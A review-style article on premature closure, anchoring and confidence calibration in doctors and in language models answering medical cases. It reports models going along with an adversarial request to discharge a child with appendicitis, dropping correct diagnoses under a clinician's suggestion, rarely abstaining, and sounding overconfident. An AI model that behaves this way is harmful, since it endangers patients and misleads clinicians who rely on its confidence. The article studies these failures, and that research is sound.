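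| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option deleted | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option deleted | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| Ordinary conversations | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial conversations | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

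The question in such a test contains all the facts about the patient, and the model cannot request more, so choosing a wrong option is not the same as ending an inquiry too soon. The model should notice that the diagnosis those facts point to isn't on the list. This resembles one part of a doctor's work, checking whether the leading diagnosis explains the findings. But exam questions normally include a right answer, so a person used to them might also pick the least bad option. Handler and colleagues did not give the test to doctors, so their results don't show whether models do worse.

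*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), which uses premature closure as a worked example, points out that a model may also express low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours responding. The effect of the safety prompt fits this explanation. One added rule reduced the average rate of false answers from about 70% to 48%, so in many cases the models could evidently abstain but had been answering by default. With the rule, Grok 3 improved the most but also got fewer of the intact questions right, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

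The conversations come from HealthBench, a collection of health questions for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The five models responded inappropriately 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked important context but showed no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% when it lacked context and might be urgent. Handler and colleagues infer that models react to signs of danger but overlook missing information.

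However, they counted failures differently in the two groups. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without asking for clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the person to appropriate care. A model that never asked a question could therefore fail every low-risk case and pass every urgent one, so the contrast doesn't show that models notice missing information better when a case is urgent. The low-risk result still shows that the models rarely asked for the context they lacked.

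Some of these failures would not count as premature closure in a doctor. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. A doctor who made such a list would be keeping the diagnosis open. The fault here was giving advice without first asking about the tremors.

The adversarial conversations are even further from the original meaning. Physicians designed these 191 messages to push models into unsafe answers. One describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and tells the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, even in some responses that named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those responses, the model followed a bad instruction despite having the right diagnosis.

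In the conversations, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. It reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in ordinary conversations and by 9 to 20 in adversarial ones. Models did not become more evasive when they had enough context to answer. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of false answers on the exam questions and the lowest on the adversarial messages. GPT-5.4 did best in the ordinary conversations, but it was also the main judge of those conversations.

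### Do models consider too few alternatives?

Another possible sign of settling too early is a poor differential diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard written cases and collected 16,254 responses. The tests ran from January to December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models received each case in stages, and medical students marked the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

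The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) and choosing tests, and generally did better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the patient. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a summary from the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) reports that every model failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, and interprets this as models narrowing to one answer too early.

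The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* explains that the rate counts any answer that is not completely right as a failure. A list that omits one expected disease fails just like a list with only one disease. The figure therefore can't show that models had narrowed to a single answer. The models also couldn't end the investigation early, because the next stage of the case arrived whatever they answered.

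OncoRounds found the same weakness even though it graded more leniently, giving half marks for partly correct alternatives. The lists of alternatives scored 43.6% on average, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis, and were the weakest part of every model's answers. Braitsch and colleagues caution that these scores are less reliable because experts disagree more about which alternatives belong on a list than about the diagnosis itself.

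Other evidence suggests that models can do well with limited information. epocrates also summarises a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) of 76 emergency department cases. Physicians compared a model's differential diagnoses with those of attending physicians, without knowing which were which. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At that stage, it identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians.

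These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A list can contain the right diagnosis and still omit several others that a doctor should consider. These omissions do no harm when the leading diagnosis is right. For the invented patient with a torn aorta, a list with "heart attack" at the top would help only if it also included the tear.

### Do models give way to someone else's diagnosis?

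In the invented case, the referral letter had already suggested a heart attack. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a suggestion like this comes after they have made their own diagnosis. It used the 1,035 cases from the same group's earlier study. Once a model had received all the evidence and given a diagnosis, the researchers told it that someone else favoured a particular wrong one and asked it to reconsider. They attributed the suggestion either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Models could abstain both before and after the suggestion.

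All seven models were less accurate after hearing from the clinicians than after hearing from the neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases after the clinicians' suggestion and in 1.4% after the neighbours'. For Med42-8B, a small medical model, the figures were 37.3% and 5.6%. Of GPT-5-mini's switches after the clinicians' suggestion, 88% were to the suggested disease. Fang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5-mini, changing only the description of who was speaking, to check that the gap was due to the source and not to some other difference in wording. The gap was smaller but remained, as accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' suggestion and 71.8% after the neighbours'.

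Some models gave up a correct diagnosis in response to these suggestions, without any new fact about the patient. Models that anchored firmly on their first diagnosis would have resisted, so this failure to weigh evidence is nearly the opposite of holding on to a first impression. A suggestion that arrives before the model has formed a view, like the one in the referral letter, might have a different effect, but *ROUNDS* did not test that order.

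Some deference to clinicians is reasonable. The researchers cite work in which pooling the diagnoses of independent physicians improved accuracy. In a further experiment, they described to the models a panel of five clinicians who disagreed, and the models' accuracy rose with each additional member who supported the right diagnosis. The researchers also cite an experiment in which bad advice made physicians less accurate, so doctors evidently share the weakness. But no doctors took the models' test, so the size of the effect in the two groups can't be compared.

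The results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Fang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning effort. The other five models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 50 cases. It was right in 68% of them after clinicians suggested the wrong diagnosis, and in 96% when four of the five panel members supported the right one.

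Other researchers have introduced biases on purpose to see whether a model can overcome them. Braitsch and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schmidgall and others, who found that cognitive biases made medical models less accurate, some much more than others. They also cite Ke and others (2024), who had several AI agents discuss difficult cases, with one acting as devil's advocate. Accuracy rose from 0% to 76%, but none of the initial diagnoses was correct, so the test could not show whether the discussion would also overturn correct ones. *ROUNDS* shows that a challenge can also move a model away from a correct diagnosis. A fair test of the devil's advocate would therefore include cases the model had already diagnosed correctly.

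### What do the traces add?

The evidence above comes from what models requested and answered. Braitsch and colleagues also looked for faults in the reasoning itself, using the full traces of 17 models. A grader model checked each trace against a list of faults that included the five biases from Croskerry's catalogue. Each evaluation covered one model's reasoning in one round of one case, and the grader found faults in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common faults were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. The rate ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

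These three faults, which Braitsch and colleagues call the "dominant failure modes", can't account for most of the errors. Across all 32 models, more than half of the diagnoses were not fully correct, but more than nine in ten traces had no labelled fault. Either most errors had other causes, such as missing information, or the traces did not show the faults that led to them.

Among the 17 models, those that made fewer requests in the last round tended to have more labelled faults in their text. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.7. Qwen3 Next 80B, which had the highest fault rate, averaged 1.1 requests in that round, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had one of the lowest, averaged 3.1. But this may simply be because weak models do badly on both measures.

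Individual labels are harder to trust. In one case, a 70-year-old man had a new nodule on his ankle, which was a relapse of lymphoma. Three models favoured Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often appears as dark patches on the skin. The grader labelled this as anchoring in Claude Sonnet 4.6, premature closure in Claude Opus 4.6 and availability bias in Kimi K2 Thinking. The three traces differ, but the models made much the same mistake. Counts of each bias mean little if the grader can label the same mistake in three different ways.

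The point at which the final diagnosis first appears in the trace might be a more objective sign, but an early mention shows only that the model thought of the diagnosis early, as an experienced doctor would in a typical case. In the same case, before requesting anything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed seven possibilities in its trace, with Kaposi's sarcoma, the wrong answer, at the top and lymphoma, the right one, also included. To tell whether the model had settled on a diagnosis, a researcher would need to see how it handled later findings.

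The label sometimes conflicts with the record of what happened. In a case of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the grader labeled MiniMax M2.5's reasoning as search satisficing because the model had not looked for a second marrow disease. But the grader also noted in comments on the same trace that problems with the test software had prevented the model from retrieving the bone marrow results.

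Other traces are more convincing because the text and the behaviour match. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a man with fever, cough and growing fatigue, without requesting any tests. A blood count would have pointed to acute leukaemia. The trace contains a discussion of which test to request first, then a decision to answer at once because the case is "clear". This fits the usual definition of premature closure well, although the trace also includes speculation about what the question "might be testing", which a doctor at the bedside would have no reason to consider.

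The most revealing example is GPT-OSS 20B's trace for a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. Her cancer had rearrangements in two genes, *MYC* and *BCL2*, and needed more intensive treatment than usual. The trace includes the test for these rearrangements, the need for intensive treatment if the result is positive, and the fact that the result is missing. It then continues, "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit", meaning the ordinary form of the disease. The model recommended standard treatment without requesting the test. The dispute about doctors was over whether those who settle on a diagnosis too early know what would distinguish the disease they missed. This trace contains that knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain the error. But Braitsch and colleagues picked this excerpt as an illustration, and it can't show how often such errors occur.

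Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) had also analyzed traces, from DeepSeek R1, which got seven of 100 medical cases wrong. Braitsch and colleagues report that its most frequent faults were anchoring and difficulty with conflicting findings, but seven errors are too few to establish which fault is the most common. The analysis also doesn't show how often the same patterns occur in traces that end in a correct diagnosis. The study of 100 errors by internists lacked a comparison with correct diagnoses too.

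## Does confidence follow accuracy, in doctors and in models?

Settling on a diagnosis early does less harm if the doctor or model also expresses doubt, because doubt is a reason to order another test or ask a colleague. This safeguard works only if confidence rises and falls with the chance of being right. Researchers have been testing this in doctors since the 1990s. The evidence on models is newer and less complete.

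### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. To measure it, a researcher groups answers by confidence and counts the right ones in each group. The figures below are an invented example for a model that gave 100 diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
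| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |

This model is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in that group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence. For this model, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The result depends partly on how the researcher divides the answers into groups, since overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out within a wide group.

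The Brier score avoids grouping by scoring each answer separately:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. An answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score the most. The model in the table scores 0.223.

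Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose another model also gets 69 of the 100 cases right but attaches 69% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of 0, and its Brier score of 0.214 is slightly better. But because its confidence is the same for every case, it can't help anyone decide which patients need a second look.

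The model in the table discriminates a little between its right and wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Simply relabelling the model's three confidence levels as 80%, 65% and 55% would correct its overconfidence, bringing the ECE to 0 and the Brier score down to 0.205. Relabelling could not help distinguish between the other model's patients, because that model gives 69% confidence for all of them.

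### Doctors on easier and harder cases

The best-known figures for doctors come from an experiment by Meyer and others (2013), in which 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages, from the history to the decisive test results. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment as evidence that calibration is worse on difficult cases.

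| | Easier cases | Harder cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 55.3% | 5.8% | 49.5 points |
| Mean confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 0.8 |

The doctors rated their confidence on a 10-point scale, and these ratings are not probabilities. One doctor may use "6" for "fairly sure" and another for "as sure as anyone could be at this stage", and people tend to avoid the ends of any scale. If the ratings are read as percentages, so that 7.2 out of 10 means 72%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These figures are only illustrative.

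The comparison between easier and harder cases is more reliable because the same doctors used the same scale for both. For both ratings to be accurate, a 0.8-point drop in confidence would have to mean a drop of almost 50 percentage points in the probability of being correct. On a straight-line conversion, a rating of 8 would then mean a probability above 100%. The doctors did notice some of the difficulty, since they wanted more reference material for the harder cases. However, the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested, which is how overconfidence could lead to premature closure. The main weakness is that there were only two hard cases, so a single misleading one could account for much of the gap.

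Friedman and others (2005) measured confidence by asking about behaviour instead of using a rating scale. Their 216 participants, split equally among medical students, residents and senior internists, listed diagnoses for difficult cases and judged how likely they would be to seek help. Confidence and correctness agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the two disagreed, participants more often doubted a right answer than trusted a wrong one, although later researchers often cite the study as evidence of overconfidence. Overconfidence made up 41% of the residents' mismatches, 36% of the senior internists' and 25% of the students'.

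In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) found a pattern like Meyer's with more cases. They showed 61 final-year medical students in Brazil 12 pictures of skin conditions. On the six easiest pictures, accuracy was 69.1% and mean confidence, converted from a 10-point scale, was 67.7%. On the other six, accuracy fell to 19.9% but confidence fell only to 55.9%. The researchers sorted the pictures by how many students got them right, so the harder group may include some that mislead without looking difficult. At the end, the students also estimated how many of the 12 they had diagnosed correctly. These counts are easier to interpret than confidence ratings, but they did not correlate significantly with the real scores either.

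Doctors' confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be somewhat higher when they are right. In Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents diagnosed eight cases each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were about 12 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Yet a resident's average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.03), so the more confident residents were hardly more accurate. If this holds on the wards, a colleague who is less sure than usual is more likely to be wrong, but comparing two colleagues' confidence does little to show who is more likely to be right.

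The paper describes the low R² as poor calibration, but R² measures how closely confidence tracks accuracy, not whether the two match. It would be perfect even if every resident were exactly 30 points too confident. Studies often use "calibration" this loosely. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, of which only 33 analysed calibration. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, 11 compared confidence in right and wrong diagnoses, which is discrimination, and 13 used correlation or regression, with some using more than one method. The review concludes that confidence is often too high or too low relative to accuracy, but it did not assess the quality of the studies.

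Their review is more useful on what changes confidence without changing accuracy. Clinicians became more confident when they received extra information, even if it had no diagnostic value, and when they were given all the facts instead of gathering their own. Early suggestions from others also strongly influenced them. When a patient's history contained an error, both novices and experienced clinicians tended towards the wrong diagnosis and stayed fairly confident. The invented referral letter that said "probable heart attack" would have both suggested a wrong diagnosis and made clinicians more confident in it.

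### When doctors' confidence does track accuracy

In one study of dermatologists, by contrast, confidence did follow accuracy. In Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, 157 dermatologists and dermatology residents made 2,445 assessments of magnified pictures of dark patches on the face, some of them melanomas. They correctly distinguished melanoma from everything else 78.1% of the time when they were confident, 65.9% when they were uncertain, and 61.4% when they were not confident. Confident answers were about equally accurate at every level of experience, from 75.9% to 79.9%.

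Confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and low confidence was a useful warning. When participants were not confident, they did only slightly better than someone who always answered "not melanoma", who would have been right for about 58% of the pictures in the collection. But the study can't show whether confidence was calibrated, because "confident" and "uncertain" don't correspond to particular success rates. The link between confidence and accuracy also became less clear when the researchers separated the answers by both experience and perceived difficulty.

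*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar match between confidence and accuracy for ear disease. Participants were more accurate and more confident in recognising acute infections than in recognising normal eardrums or fluid without infection. Both studies used pictures and a short list of possible answers. A doctor facing an open question may not think of the right disease at all, in which case it can't lower the doctor's confidence in another.

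### Can feedback improve calibration?

Doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was right, so feedback is an obvious remedy to try. In a study by Kuhn and colleagues, it did not significantly improve either of two measures of calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. The researchers randomly divided 69 first-year general practice residents in Rotterdam into two groups. All of them diagnosed 12 cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and one group saw the correct diagnosis after each case.

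Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback lowered residents' confidence in correct diagnoses from 6.5 to 5.9. Their confidence in wrong diagnoses hardly differed (5.3 without feedback and 5.1 with it), so the gap between the two shrank from 1.2 points to 0.8. The researchers did not test that change, but it suggests that seeing their mistakes made the residents less confident overall without helping them recognize later mistakes. An earlier trial had found that feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that participants in that trial could have improved by raising their confidence in every answer, since nearly all their answers were right.

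Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had a better result with chest X-rays in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. Interns diagnosed 20 X-rays with or without feedback, then 10 new ones without feedback. Of the 125 interns, 116 finished.

| Feedback during practice | Correct on new X-rays | Mean confidence (0 to 10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
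| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis with explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

The interns who received feedback mostly got better at reading X-rays, and their accuracy caught up with their confidence. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy. Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, but the test included only two.

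Reconsidering a diagnosis has a similar limit. In the Brazilian experiment, one group of students listed the features for and against their first diagnosis and two alternatives. Their final accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 38.4% for students who did a word puzzle instead. Neither confidence nor calibration differed significantly between the groups. Nearly all the successes in these trials were gains in accuracy, which are worthwhile but don't make people better at recognising the cases they will get wrong.

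### How to measure a model's confidence

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in one of four ways, because there is no single value to look up. The four measures can disagree about the same answer.

- A number on request. The user asks the model to add a percentage to its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and models tend to favour a few high values such as 90% and 95%.
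- Token probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, the software can read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. Not every provider releases these figures. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models for this reason. The figure can also mislead after a trace, because once the text says "so the answer is B", the letter B becomes almost certain however weak the argument was.
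- Agreement across repeated answers. A researcher runs the same case 20 times and takes the share of runs that give the most common diagnosis. This exposes wavering, but a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis 20 times appears 100% confident.
- Hedging words. A researcher looks for phrases such as "possibly" or "not sure" in the trace.

Omar and others (2025) used the first method, asking 12 models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer to 1,965 medical exam questions. Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%. GPT-4o was therefore underconfident on average, but its confidence was only about 5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the largest gap of any model. For the residents who diagnosed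 eight cases each, the gap was 12 points, though on different questions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning traces became common, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Do models abstain when they should?

Confidence matters because it informs the decision to answer or investigate further, but that decision also depends on how harmful an error would be. If missing a torn aorta is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a doctor should order the scan whenever the chance of a tear exceeds about 2%. Even a perfectly calibrated doctor who is 95% sure of a heart attack might need to order it, because the remaining 5% could include a more than 2% chance of a tear. Abstention is therefore only an indirect measure of confidence, and a model's training or instructions may also favour answering.

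Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, built a test called MedQAbstain from standard medical exam questions. Like Handler and colleagues, they removed the right answer. They also added an explicit "I abstain" option, and their instructions described abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, which gave the models less reason to treat the task as an ordinary exam. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options, leaving no facts about a patient to support an answer. But answering a hidden question is an unusual task, and failing it is better evidence of a habit of answering than of poor judgment about evidence.

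Machcha and colleagues deleted evidence instead of the answer, which is closer to clinical practice. They took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical training. GPT-4.1-mini identified the most important clue in each question and rewrote the question without it. The table shows results for AMBOSS when the answer list included an option to abstain and the prompt contained no worked examples.

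| Model | Correct, full question | Correct, clue deleted | Abstained, full question | Abstained, clue deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55.3% | 43.7% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3% | 24.7% | 36.7% | 45.4% |

When the clue was missing, GPT-4.1 answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly and never abstained. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but it also abstained on more than a third of the questions that included the clue.

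Reviewers also judged 49 of the altered questions to which Qwen models had responded. They thought a human expert would abstain on 38 of them, but the models abstained on only five of those (13%). The models also abstained on two of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. There were only two unnecessary abstentions, but the abstention rate was no lower on those 11 questions than on the 38 where abstaining was right. The samples are small, but they provide no indication that the models abstained because evidence was missing.

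The rest of the results call for caution. The prompt discouraged abstaining by telling models that one option was correct and asking them to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". The zeros for GPT models may also be partly due to an error in the data. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on AMBOSS fell from 45% to 21%, not far above guessing, and a model that was guessing would sometimes choose the abstention option by accident. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini's published accuracy is identical to the last decimal whether or not the clue was deleted.

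The study can't show whether writing a reasoning trace makes a model more or less willing to abstain. The paper also reports that turning on "thinking" mode made Qwen models abstain slightly less, but for AMBOSS, the figures in the "thinking" column equal the average of two other sets of results, one with worked examples and one without. Both sets came from runs that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

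It also concludes that offering an abstention option makes models more uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses token probabilities to build a set of options that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. But an abstention option lengthens the list, so the set can grow by one even if the model ranks the medical answers the same way. In one of the two versions of the measure, the sets for GPT-4.1-nano with step-by-step prompting included every option both before and after the abstention option was added, so the average set grew from 5.7 to 6.7.

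Newer models can be cautious when caution is part of the task. In Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), 20 models read summaries of invented general-practice patients and decided whether to flag a dangerous condition to the doctor. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer, missed 1.9% of the serious cases and raised a false alarm in 27.7% of the harmless ones. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 2.2% and 27.3%. Leaning towards false alarms is sensible here because the scoring penalises a miss seven times as heavily as a false alarm, which implies raising the alarm whenever the chance of danger exceeds roughly one in eight.

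The same models gave a probability for each diagnosis, but the safety score ignores these probabilities. Cortico, which sells clinical software, also excluded the most ambiguous patients, for whom doubt matters most. Its validation relied on judgements by two of the ranked models, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules. The results still make it hard to argue that current models always err towards reassurance. A model that never selects "I abstain" in an exam may still recommend an urgent referral when the prompt offers that option as a normal part of the job.

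### Do models revise their judgement by the right amount?

Confidence should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Medical schools assess this with script concordance tests. Each question gives a situation, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and asks how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the invented patient, a question might start with a suspected heart attack and add that blood pressure is 40 points lower in one arm than in the other.

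The test's questions have no single right answer, so each response earns marks according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. If six of ten experts answered −2, three answered −1 and one answered 0, −2 earns a full mark, −1 earns half a mark and 0 earns a sixth of a mark. This rewards the ability to judge how strong a piece of evidence is, which exam questions with one right answer barely test.

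McCoy and others (2025) gave 750 such questions to ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Both models score much higher on ordinary medical exams. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, so they treated weak or irrelevant findings as decisive. Training a model to reason did not guarantee a higher score, since DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored lower than GPT-4o, which is not one.

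The researchers plausibly interpret the extreme answers as overconfidence, but the test scores answers against expert opinion, not the patient's true condition. A model that reacts more strongly than the panel is occasionally right. Candidates can also gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale, because panels tend to spread their votes. The models tested are several generations old, and o3's lead suggests that newer ones may do better.

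### Does doubt in the trace predict error?

Outside medicine, models' confidence seems to follow their accuracy. Vanhoyweghen and others (2025) examined traces from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level exam questions and competition mathematics. Of the features they tested, words such as "guess" and "stuck" were the best sign of a wrong answer, and confident language was a weaker sign of a right one. Doubt in a trace is therefore a reason to check the answer, but a lack of doubt is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

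There is little medical evidence. Among the DeepSeek R1 traces that Moëll and others analysed, longer ones were more likely to end in a wrong diagnosis. The extra length might reflect uncertainty, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven errors. Individual traces can mislead. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's trace for the man with undiagnosed leukaemia described the case as "clear".

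Counting hedging words is also riskier in medicine than in mathematics, because a good differential diagnosis is full of them. A careful doctor should consider that "this could be a torn aorta." Treating every "could" as doubt would penalize the traces that consider the most alternatives. The doubt that matters is about the final diagnosis, or about a missing test that could change it. GPT-OSS 20B's trace for the woman with lymphoma expressed this kind of doubt about the missing genetic result.

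Turning words into numbers adds another uncertainty. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* uses equivalents from a survey of 121 people, in which "certain" corresponded to 96%, "probable" to 68%, "possible" to 51% and "improbable" to 12%. These are averages of what people understand by the words, so a model's "probable" diagnoses may not be right 68% of the time. A researcher could check by collecting a few hundred of them and counting how many were correct, as with diagnoses grouped by percentage.

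A model's wording affects the reader. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked 162 people who reported medical training or experience to answer licensing exam questions, then read a model's analysis and reconsider. Their confidence rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 45.7% to 57.5%, so some of the extra confidence was justified. But when the model was wrong, 10.3% of those who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

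### Do models stay confident as cases get harder?

Models' confidence probably also fails to follow their accuracy, but the evidence is less direct than it is for doctors. When Machcha and colleagues removed the decisive clue, GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped by 15 percentage points and its abstention rate stayed at zero. This resembles the internists whose confidence barely changed between easier and harder cases. However, GPT-4.1's confidence could have fallen without falling far enough to make it abstain. The conformal sets got larger when the clue was missing, but this doesn't settle the question, because they have to grow whenever accuracy falls to keep including the right answer 90% of the time.

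*Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* tested Ada, an older kind of AI that asks patients about their symptoms and lists possible diseases with probabilities. Ada put the correct diagnosis first in 54% of assessments, compared with 32% for physicians. Overall, Ada and the physicians both gave their correct diagnoses higher probabilities than their wrong ones. On difficult cases, though, Ada gave its wrong diagnoses higher probabilities than its correct ones.

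A direct comparison would give doctors and current reasoning models the same cases, graded for difficulty beforehand, and ask both for a probability instead of a rating. It would need far more than two hard cases and several answers from each model on every case. Studies of doctors used scales that don't translate into probabilities, and most studies of models measured abstention. Both groups often express too little doubt when they are wrong, but there is no common scale yet for judging which does it more.

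## Does sound reasoning on paper go with a correct diagnosis?

Stated confidence is a weak guide to whether a diagnosis is right, so a reader might check the reasoning instead. Hospitals do this when they review records after something has gone wrong, teachers do it when they mark trainees' notes, and researchers now do it with models' traces. In doctors, sound reasoning and correct diagnoses are only loosely linked. The link is harder to judge in models, partly because the usual scoring rubric gives no points for a correct diagnosis.

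### Faults in doctors' records

The 2005 study of 100 errors by internists had no correct diagnoses for comparison. Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*. They reviewed the records of all 247 patients in their study, whatever the outcome. The patients had breathlessness, and 72 physicians treated them at five Dutch hospitals in 2007 and 2008.

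Seven recently retired internists agreed on the steps a doctor should consider when diagnosing breathlessness. Four of them then reviewed the records, one reviewer per record, about four months after the patient went home. They went through the whole process, from taking the history to verifying the diagnosis during the stay, and noted any information the doctor had failed to gather or had misinterpreted. The definition of a fault was deliberately broad, covering anything that contributed to a diagnostic error or could have.

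The reviewers found 565 faults in 163 of the 247 records (66%), but a diagnostic error in only 34 (13.8%) and harm to the patient in 28 (11.3%). Eight patients had both an error and harm.

| | Records | With a diagnostic error | With harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | 163 | 28 (17%) | 23 (14%) |
| No fault | 84 | 6 (7%) | 5 (6%) |

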